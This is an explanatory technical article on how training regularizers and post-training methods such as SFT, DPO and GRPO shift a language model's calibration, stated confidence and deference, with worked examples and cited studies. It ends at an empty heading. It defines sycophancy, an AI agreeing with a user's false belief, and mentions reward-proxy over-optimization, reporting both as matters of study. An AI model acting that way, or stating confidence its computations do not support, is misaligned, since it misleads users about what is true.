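# How Training Regularizers Affect a Language Model's Confidence, Hedging and Deference

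## What are regularizers, and what is an epistemic disposition?

A regularizer is a term or procedure that developers add to a machine-learning model's training, beyond the goal of fitting the data or earning reward, to make the model favour some solutions over others. Statisticians used such terms long before neural networks, mainly to stop flexible models from memorising noise. Developers of language models use regularizers for the same purpose and to keep long training runs stable. Five recur in the literature: label smoothing, dropout, weight decay, entropy bonuses and KL penalties.

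All five affect the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible continuations of a text, either directly or through the network's weights. Those probabilities also reflect the model's uncertainty. A setting that an engineer chose to keep training from diverging could therefore affect how honestly the model conveys what it knows, including how sure it sounds, how often it declines to answer, and how quickly it drops a correct answer when a user objects. A model's *epistemic disposition* is its set of stable tendencies like these. Most of the difficulty of the subject is in working out how a change in the probabilities affects what the model writes, which is much less certain than a regularizer's effect on the probabilities, which can often be derived algebraically.

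### Logits, probabilities and two measures of spread

A language model reads a text and computes one number, a *logit*, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The *softmax* function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the only possible next tokens are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A model's *token confidence* in a next token is the probability it assigns to that token, so its token confidence in Canberra is 66.5%.

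Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the training text continues with "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.41. If it continued with "Melbourne" instead, the loss would be 2.41. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

*Entropy*, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out a distribution is. Here it is 0.83. The maximum is 1.10, when all three tokens are equally likely, and the minimum is 0, when one token has all the probability.

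If further training doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the entropy falls to 0.44. The model is now more confident, but the answers keep the same order, with Canberra first, so accuracy measured on the top answer does not change.

*KL divergence*, $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$, measures how far the new distribution $p$ has moved from the old one $q$. Here it is 0.116. The reverse, $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, is 0.160, because it averages over the old probabilities, which give more weight to the two cities that the new distribution has nearly ruled out. The order matters a lot in practice because it determines which kinds of change a penalty discourages most.

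### The stages of training and the five regularizers

*Pretraining* teaches a network to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training on examples of the responses an assistant should give. In *reinforcement learning*, the model then writes its own responses, and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely.

One source of reward is human preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers fit a reward model to their preferences, then train the language model to score well on it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that the learned reward is only a proxy, and cite a controlled study in which the proxy score kept rising while a stronger "gold" reward peaked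 and then fell. A common safeguard is to keep the model close to a *reference model*, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. In one simple version, if six of eight responses are right and a right answer gets a reward of 1, the right ones score +0.25 and the wrong ones −0.75.

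The five regularizers enter at different points:

- Label smoothing, in pretraining or SFT, moves a small share of the target probability from the correct token to the others.
- Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step, mostly in the supervised stages.
- Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update. It can act at any stage and is standard in pretraining.
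- An entropy bonus rewards the model, during reinforcement learning, for keeping its distribution spread out. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives its purpose as exploration: a model that always writes the same response never discovers a better one.
- A KL penalty subtracts from the reward as the model moves away from the reference model. The *KL coefficient*, β, sets its weight, and a larger β means a stronger pull back.

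### What is implicit about them

Writers on this subject often call such influences implicit. The word refers to the effect on behaviour, since nobody sets weight decay to 0.1 in order to make a model hedge less or apologise more. The regularizers themselves are mostly explicit settings, such as the weight decay value in a configuration file.

"Implicit regularization" is an established term for the bias of the optimizer itself. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the optimizer tends to reach some of them rather than others even when the loss is the same for all. In least-squares regression with more unknowns than equations, for example, gradient descent that starts from zero arrives at the solution with the smallest weights, although the loss does not penalize large ones. Removing all five regularizers from a recipe would leave this bias in place.

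Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, compared implicit and explicit regularization in image classifiers. They argued that networks relying on implicit regularization could classify well and still give poor probabilities. They added explicit penalties on the size of the logits. One of these penalties raised a standard classifier's accuracy on a 100-class benchmark from 74.6% to 76.2% and reduced its calibration error, defined below, from 14.0% to 4.7%. An added penalty can therefore change confidence far more than it changes accuracy. Image classifiers don't write sentences, so the experiment has no bearing on hedging or deference.

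### Four levels at which uncertainty shows

Ask a language model for the capital of Australia and its uncertainty can show in four places.

Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to a token. It is exact and takes little compute, but it applies to a token rather than a claim. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia and its response opens with "The capital is", the probability of "The" reflects a choice of phrasing. *Answer confidence* is the share of sampled responses that give the same answer, whatever the wording. If eight out of ten name Canberra, answer confidence is 80%. *Stated confidence* is the certainty that the model expresses, in words ("almost certainly") or as a number ("90% sure"). Abstaining and deferring are behaviours. A model abstains when it writes that it does not know, and defers when, for example, it agrees with a user who says the capital must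 surely be Sydney. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even though it is false.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, similarly distinguish token probabilities, verbalized confidence and behavioural signals, and warn that these are not interchangeable. A model can have accurate token probabilities and inaccurate stated confidence, or the reverse. Regularizers' formulas apply to token probabilities, but users see only the text, so an improvement in the probabilities may not improve what users read.

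### Calibration and discrimination

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it holds at 70%, 70% are right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

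*Discrimination* is a separate property: how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Take two invented models that each answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right.

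| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each of the 7 right answers | 70% | 99% |
| Confidence in each of the 3 wrong answers | 70% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.277 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all ten answers the same confidence, so it is useless for deciding which ones to check. Model B is badly overconfident, since the answers it gives 90% are all wrong, but discarding its answers below 95% leaves seven, all correct. Model B's overconfidence is also easier to fix, because a simple rescaling can lower the 90% without changing the ranking. No rescaling can rank Model A's answers, since their confidence scores are identical.

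The example also shows that ECE depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. If all of Model B's answers go into one group from 90% to 100%, its ECE is 0.263 instead of 0.277. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that published values depend on grouping choices that researchers rarely justify. They also describe the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It needs no groups and reflects both virtues. Lower scores are better, and Model A scores 0.210 against Model B's 0.243.

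### Honesty is a separate matter

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. It is honest, as the term is used here, when what it expresses matches what its own computations support. Suppose a model names the same city in 95 of 100 samples and states that it is 95% sure. The statement is honest because it matches the model's answer confidence, even if the model is wrong on half of such questions and is therefore miscalibrated.

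A model can also have a low calibration error without being honest about its confidence. Suppose Model A states 70% confidence on every question, but its answer confidence is near 100% on some questions and near 40% on others. Its statements would still have an ECE of zero, because its overall accuracy is 70%, but they would hide a difference in confidence that the model could have reported.

Whether a language model has beliefs in any full sense is disputed, but the following tests do not depend on settling that question. An experimenter can measure the model's confidence in an answer by sampling, read its stated confidence from the text, and check whether the two agree. To test for sycophancy, the experimenter can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. If the answer changes to match a false opinion, the user's approval, rather than evidence, probably caused the change.

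### Which of the five are in use

Open-model developers publish enough of their training settings to show that the five regularizers are in very unequal use.

Weight decay is nearly universal in pretraining, and its value hardly varies. NVIDIA reports 0.1 in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) it kept the Super settings except for the learning-rate schedule. DeepSeek used 0.1 with both optimizers in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). According to *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026), OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also uses 0.1 but exempts the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Ai2 also exempts the embeddings in *Olmo 3* (2025). The choice of 0.1 seems to reflect custom more than careful tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) treats 0.1 as the standard default but reports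 that a larger value gave the lowest pretraining loss in some training regimes.

Dropout and label smoothing rarely appear in these recipes. *GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, reports training with a weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout, and does not mention label smoothing. DeepSeek's list of pretraining settings for V4 includes neither technique. An omission is weaker evidence than a stated zero, but these lists include even the optimizer's numerical constants, so a developer who had used either technique would have had good reason to list it.

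*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds strong results both with and without entropy bonuses and concludes that their importance depends heavily on context. The coefficient is hard to choose. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how a large one makes entropy rise sharply and a small one has no effect, which has led researchers to use coefficients that adjust themselves during training. The final reinforcement learning objective for Olmo 3 has no entropy term. For GLM-4.5, Z.ai instead dealt with shrinking diversity by raising the sampling temperature (which flattens the distribution that responses are drawn from) whenever the average reward levelled off.

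Most reinforcement learning for reasoning no longer uses the KL penalty, which was once standard in RLHF. Z.ai left it out for GLM-4.5, and in *GLM-5* (2026) removed it to speed up improvement. Ai2 dropped it for Olmo 3, calling this common practice, and found that this caused neither over-optimization nor instability. Olmo 3's training mix included open-ended chat graded by another language model, so the omission is not limited to mathematics and code. The KL divergence between its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and the reference model grew gradually during the run. The five runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used no KL term, entropy term or weight decay. DeepSeek is an exception because it kept the penalty in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), but it varied the strength by domain and found that mathematics did better with a weak penalty or none.

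KL divergence is still used in other parts of training. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with direct preference optimization (DPO) before reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Its KL penalty is implicit, because the form of the loss pulls the model towards the reference model without an added term. Ai2 set β to 5. In the last stage of DeepSeek-V4, the model learns from more than ten specialist teachers by minimising its KL divergence from them. The divergence is then the objective itself, not a penalty added to another objective. DeepSeek says only that the settings for the specialists' reinforcement learning stayed close to its earlier work, so it is unclear whether that training used a KL penalty, or how strong it was.

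Comparing such numbers across reports requires caution because β can mean different things. In GLM-5, β = 2 limits the mismatch between two copies of the model's probabilities and is unrelated to a KL penalty. Bista uses β for the weight of an entropy bonus. Even the 5 in Olmo 3 applies to log-probabilities divided by response length, so it is not directly comparable to a coefficient applied to the log-probabilities of whole responses.

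OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable record for their flagship models. Their system cards cover capabilities and safety tests at length but do not give a weight decay or a KL coefficient. Calibration results are missing even more widely. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included some, but later releases did not. An outsider can download an open model's weights, measure its calibration and compare the results with the published recipe, but can at best sample a closed model's answers, with no recipe to compare them with.

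## Why is a pretrained model calibrated, and when does that stop?

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest only when the model gives each continuation the probability with which it actually occurs. This is the main reason *base models*, which have only been pretrained, tend to be well calibrated. A regularizer's effect on confidence is a change from that baseline.

### Why cross-entropy favours the true probability

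Take a large set of questions that a model cannot tell apart, and suppose that its top answer is right for 60% of them. If the model gives that answer probability $q$ and an alternative the rest, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q)$$

The loss is 0.673 at $q$ = 0.6, 0.696 at 0.7 and 1.848 at 0.99. Its slope is zero only at 0.6, so the loss is higher if the model is either more or less confident than that.

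Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is also proper. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE is not, because a uniform confidence like Model A's can bring it to zero.

### Local loss optimality

No real training run reaches the lowest possible loss, so the argument needs a weaker premise. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that training makes the simple adjustments that would lower the loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on the questions where its confidence is 70%. By the formula above, reducing its confidence to 60% on those questions would lower the loss by 0.023 per question, so training should already have made that adjustment.

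A model is *locally loss-optimal* if no adjustment in a given family would lower its loss. Models with lower loss may still exist, but those adjustments can't produce them.

Suppose we add an amount $w$ to the log-probability of the top answer, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. At $w = 0$, the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ equals confidence minus accuracy, which here is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If the slope is zero at every level of confidence, the model is calibrated at every level.

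If such adjustments could reduce a predictor's loss only slightly, the predictor is close to calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), which introduced the idea, bounded a predictor's calibration error from above and below in terms of how much these adjustments could reduce its loss. In the version that Nakkiran and colleagues prove for cross-entropy, a calibration error of $c$ means the loss could fall by at least $2c^2$. For an error of 0.1, that is at least 0.02, close to the 0.023 in the example. At $c$ = 0.01 the guaranteed reduction is only 0.0002, so there is little pressure during training to remove the last percentage point of error.

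*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a single adjustment. Take all the texts whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale the whole distribution to sum to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ has size δ, the difference between the model's total probability for that group of texts and the group's share of the training distribution. If the model puts 70% of its probability on the group and the true share is 60%, δ is 0.1, and an $s$ slightly below 1 would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to learn this rescaling should therefore finish pretraining with a small δ. However, δ is a much weaker test of calibration than ECE because it checks only one threshold. Even a model that has learned nothing from its training data and spreads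 its probability evenly over all texts has a δ of zero.

Kalai and colleagues use δ to show that a calibrated base model still makes things up. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. The paper proves that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training data, minus δ. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but the training text does not look like that. Calibration in this sense is agreement with the training text, so δ would be large.

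### From tokens to answers

Cross-entropy scores tokens, while answer confidence concerns meaning. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are three different token sequences with one answer, and nothing in the loss groups them together. Nakkiran and colleagues explain how calibrated answers could emerge anyway. Their argument has a definition and three steps, with unequal support:

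1. A function sorts every possible response into a class according to its answer. The model's probability for a class is the sum of its probabilities for all the responses in it. This is a definition and needs no proof.
2. The model is perfectly calibrated on answers if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for adjustments such as "where answer confidence is 70%, lower the probability of every response in the top class". They prove this for any way of grouping responses.
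3. Pretraining leaves the model locally loss-optimal for every adjustment that is easy to learn. This is a conjecture. An earlier theorem gives partial support: if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, the best-fitting member of a family of slightly larger networks is locally loss-optimal for them. Actual training may not find that best-fitting member.
4. The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. They prove a weaker statement, that a small circuit added to the model could compute the adjusted token probabilities from such predictions. A circuit can be small and still be hard to learn.

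Suppose the model's answer confidence in Canberra is 70% and should be 60%. The circuit multiplies the probability of each possible next token by $1 - 0.357g$ and rescales, where $g$ is the chance that a response continuing with that token will end up naming Canberra. If the token is "Canberra", $g$ is 1 and its probability falls by a factor of 0.857. If it is "Sydney", $g$ is 0 and its probability rises by a factor of 1.333. If it is "The", the chance of naming Canberra is still 70%, so the token's probability does not change and the correction comes later, at the name of the city. The circuit requires a value for $g$ before the response has begun, so the mechanism depends on the model being able to predict its own answers, but not on its being able to identify the correct one.

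This explanation predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly but may lose calibration when they reason step by step, because a network usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. It gives no reason to expect calibration in models trained with reinforcement learning or DPO, since neither method minimises cross-entropy, but it does not rule it out.

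### The tests

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared base models with *instruct* models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K at school level and OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly at competition level) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). They asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning, and estimated a model's confidence in its answers from 50 sampled responses to each question.

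Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or in a sentence. Many of the instruct models were not, and most of those were overconfident. These are the errors for three Qwen3 models on the competition problems, on a smoothed version of ECE:

| | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
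| Base, reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruct, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruct, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruct, reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error around 0.95 is possible only if the model is almost certain of answers that are nearly all wrong. These values need careful interpretation because Qwen models often reasoned at length even when told to reply in a word, and the experimenters discarded those long replies, leaving an unrepresentative sample. In the sentence row, which is a fairer comparison, the instruct models' error is still more than 15 times that of the base models.

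Reasoning worsened the base models' calibration by making them underconfident rather than overconfident. The most common answer among the 50 samples was usually right, but it often accounted for only a modest share of them.

Model size made little difference to calibration. Among base models that answered directly, the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that calibration improved with scale, but they measured token confidence.

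Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition about self-prediction. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's distribution of answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. The model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted well, and poorly calibrated where it predicted badly, which happened with step-by-step reasoning and with full-sentence answers from the smallest model. This is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and style, but it closely matches what the theory predicts.

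### What a penalty does to the optimum

If a model is calibrated because the slope of its loss is zero, adding a penalty to the loss can disturb that calibration. Suppose training minimises $L + \lambda R$, where $L$ is the cross-entropy, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. At the calibrated solution the slope of $L$ is zero, so the slope of the total is $\lambda$ times the slope of $R$. Unless that is also zero, training can lower the total by moving the model away from the calibrated solution.

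For a concrete case, take a set of questions on which the top answer is right 90% of the time, and let $z$ be its logit relative to the only alternative. The calibrated value is $z$ = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Now add a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} z^2$, which discourages large logits. Setting the slope of the total to zero gives

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence} = \lambda z$$

With λ = 0.01 the best confidence is 88.0%, and with λ = 0.05 it is 82.3%. The penalty makes the model underconfident by an amount equal to the penalty's slope. If the top answer were right half the time, the calibrated logit would be zero, where the penalty has no slope, so the model would stay calibrated.

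A penalty can also move the weights in a direction that doesn't change the model's confidence. Whether a regularizer disturbs calibration, and in which direction, depends on its gradient. The argument also assumes that the main objective is cross-entropy. In reinforcement learning, the model that maximizes the reward need not be calibrated, so a term that pulls the model away from that optimum might improve calibration.

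### When a penalty can help

The calculation assumes that the training data match the true frequencies, but real training sets are finite, and a network can memorise them. Suppose the top answer is right on 90% of the training questions but on only 82% of new ones. Without the penalty, the model assigns that answer a probability of 90% and is overconfident by eight points on new questions. With λ = 0.05, it assigns 82.3%, which is almost exactly right. The penalty therefore improves calibration here, although it worsens it when training data are unlimited.

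*The Calibration Generalization Gap* supports this reading. It finds that models whose error is similar on training and test data are well calibrated, and suggests that narrowing that difference, for example by adding data or using a smaller model, should also improve calibration. Overfitting may also explain why the logit penalties that Joo and Chung added to image classifiers reduced calibration error so much. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers of image classifiers often continue training while the test loss rises, because they care about accuracy. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. A pretrained language model therefore has little overconfidence from overfitting for a regularizer to remove, though SFT on a small dataset probably leaves more.

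Calibration can also fail when the test differs from the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory not to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If people often write the false answer, a model that matches their writing will be confident in it. A regularizer that lowered all confidence would incidentally reduce this error, but it would make the model underconfident elsewhere. Rewording a question can also shift the distribution of answers. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, treat that as a failure to generalize and pool a model's answers over several paraphrases. They report that this improves uncertainty estimates, but they measure the improvement with AUROC, which tests discrimination rather than calibration.

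### Does fine-tuning do the damage, or only reinforcement learning?

The best-known evidence that a model can lose calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave each answer to multiple-choice questions with how often that answer was right. The two matched closely in the pretrained model and less closely after reinforcement learning. The plots show only two checkpoints, so they can't be used to separate the effects of any training steps in between.

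In theory, SFT should preserve calibration, at least on data like its training data, because it minimises cross-entropy, as pretraining does. Training on rewards can make the model overconfident. In the earlier example, the top answer is right on 60% of the questions and the alternative is right on the rest. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that samples its top answer with probability $q$ earns 0.6$q$ + 0.4(1 − $q$) = 0.4 + 0.2$q$ on average. This is highest when $q$ = 1, so the best policy is to give the top answer every time and be wrong on 40% of the questions. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes the general form of this argument for GRPO and similar algorithms, and extends it to DPO. The DPO loss depends on how much the better response's probability has risen relative to the worse one's, compared with the reference model, not on whether the resulting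 probabilities are accurate.

Several experiments agree with the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one line: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated and the other two were better. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on identical data and averaged the results over seven tasks:

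| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues say in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but ECE fell under both. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, since a model that stays equally confident and is right more often has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. This fits the GRPO results, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. The experiment also favoured SFT, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident, and the training data covered all seven test tasks. It shows that SFT can repair calibration on a task, but it doesn't show that SFT preserves calibration.

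Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3 models to sort prompts into safe and unsafe and tested them on a different collection of prompts. For the 4B model, ECE was 18.2% before training, 8.3% after SFT and 12.2% after GRPO without a KL penalty. But the SFT models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, and the confidence score was the probability of the final "safe" or "unsafe" token. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, that token repeats it with a probability close to 1. Sampling several lines of reasoning and counting how often each conclusion came up might have shown more doubt.

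Other studies find that calibration starts to worsen at SFT. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence after SFT on a general test of knowledge, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) extends the finding to many languages. Both attribute the overconfidence to the difference between the SFT data and the test. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and finds that the model's confidence began to inflate at SFT. By the paper's measure, confidently wrong answers rose from about 0.3% in the base model to 2.8% after DPO and 3.8% after RLVR, so most of the rise came before RLVR.

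*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models regardless of the chat template, so the chat format does not explain the difference. Like most comparisons of released models, this one does not separate the effects of SFT from those of reinforcement learning. That limitation may be why Nakkiran and colleagues changed their abstract, which attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning" in the 2025 version and to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the ICLR 2026 version.

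Studies disagree partly because they measure confidence differently. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared the first and last epochs of SFT in 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score. Results were worse at the last epoch in 110 of them, but significantly worse in only two. However, its measure tests only whether confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, so it could miss a model that had become uniformly overconfident. Results also depend on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), SFT left confidence most useful partway through a chain of reasoning, for deciding when to stop. Reinforcement learning made it poorly calibrated before the reasoning began but most useful at the end, for picking out reliable answers. A study that measured confidence at only one of these points could favour either method, depending on the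 point.

Measurement does not explain everything, since *The Alignment Paradox* applied the same measures at every stage and still found inflation at SFT. The starting model and the choice of test probably explain more. SFT improved calibration when the starting model was overconfident and the test used the same kind of task as the training. It tended to harm calibration when the base model was already calibrated and the test was unlike the training data. Local loss optimality is compatible with both results because it implies calibration only on data like the training data. A reward for correct answers does not guarantee calibration on any data, so the case against reinforcement learning is stronger in theory, even though SFT can do much of the damage in practice.

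## Does label smoothing make a model's doubt more accurate?

Label smoothing changes the targets that a model learns from. Ordinary training gives the token that came next in the text a target probability of 1 and every other token 0. With smoothing, the developer sets aside a small share ε, usually 0.1, and divides it equally among all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary. If $y$ is the token that came next and $q_k$ is the probability the model gives to token $k$, the loss becomes

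$$L = -\sum_{k} \left[(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}\{k=y\} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\right] \ln q_k$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{k=y\}$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest.

Label smoothing makes a model less confident on average, which can correct overconfidence. But accurate doubt also requires the model to be less confident in the answers that are likely to be wrong, and smoothing has been much less successful at this.

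### The optimum

Take a set of cases that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose that token $k$ comes next in a share $p_k$ of them. Averaging the loss over these cases replaces $\mathbf{1}\{k=y\}$ with $p_k$. The result is an ordinary cross-entropy, measured against the distribution in the brackets instead of the true one. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the distribution that scores it, so the best the model can do is

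$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With ε = 0.1 and four possible answers, this gives:

| True probability | Best probability under smoothing |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.925 |
| 0.90 | 0.835 |
| 0.60 | 0.565 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 0.00 | 0.025 |

The model ends up underconfident in its top answer by ε($p$ − 1/$K$). With four possible answers and ε = 0.1, that is 7.5 points when the answer is certain and nothing when all four are equally likely. The size of the correction depends on ε, $K$ and the true probability, not on how overconfident the model would otherwise have been. Like the penalty on large logits, label smoothing improves calibration on new questions if the model would otherwise have been overconfident by a similar amount, and can worsen it if not.

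In this formula, a higher $p$ always gives a higher $q$. A model that reached this optimum would therefore rank its answers exactly as before, and its discrimination would not change. The models in the ranking experiments described below must therefore fall short of the optimum.

### A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At that size, ε/$K$ is 0.00000078, so a token that is certain to come next gets a probability of 0.900001 at the optimum, and all the other tokens share the remaining 10%. Perhaps ten of those would also have made sense in the context. Together they get less than 0.001%, so almost all of the 10% goes to irrelevant tokens, such as fragments of code or of words in other scripts.

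Label smoothing adds doubt without regard to which wrong answers are plausible, which isn't what a user would want. If the training text names Canberra as the capital of Australia, smoothing gives "Sydney" the same extra probability as a semicolon.

Suppose a model at this optimum samples a 20-token answer at temperature 1 (from its unmodified probabilities), and every token in the answer is certain. The chance of avoiding every irrelevant token is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, so roughly 88% of such answers would contain at least one. Discarding very unlikely tokens during sampling removes the problem, and a short SFT run may stop well before the optimum. But anyone who measures answer confidence by sampling at temperature 1 could mistake this noise for uncertainty about the answer.

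### The confidence penalty

Apart from a constant, the smoothed loss equals

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \varepsilon\,D_{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy and $u$ is the uniform distribution. In this form, smoothing is a penalty that pulls the model towards giving every token the same probability.

Reversing the KL divergence gives a different regularizer. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, borrowed the idea of an entropy bonus from reinforcement learning and applied it to supervised training. Their *confidence penalty* subtracts a multiple of the model's entropy from the loss, which amounts to adding $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, u)$. The two penalties differ most for a model that is nearly certain. With four answers:

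| Model's probabilities | Label smoothing: $D_{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$ | Confidence penalty: $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 and three of 0.01 | 2.08 | 1.22 |
| 0.9997 and three of 0.0001 | 5.52 | 1.38 |

The confidence penalty cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39, while the smoothing penalty grows without limit as any token's probability approaches zero. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) describes this unlimited growth as a drawback of smoothing, because a language model should be able to rule out ungrammatical continuations.

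Both groups wanted better task performance. On a small language-modelling benchmark, Pereyra and colleagues lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 78.4 to 76.6 with smoothing and to 74.7 with the confidence penalty. In translation, smoothing performed slightly better than the confidence penalty. Meister and colleagues suspected that this ranking was due to a coarse search over the strength of each penalty. After a finer search, they found that the two, and a family of penalties between them, performed about equally well.

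Their results also show that a model's task score is a poor guide to its confidence. On one German–English dataset, the model trained without a penalty had a translation score of 35.7 and a normalized entropy of 0.10. Tuned label smoothing gave 37.2 and 0.40, and a tuned confidence penalty gave 37.5 and 0.81. The last two models translated almost equally well, but by this measure the second spread its probabilities about twice as widely. A developer who chooses the smoothing strength ε to improve the task score therefore has no particular reason to expect accurate confidence as well.

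### Calibration after fine-tuning

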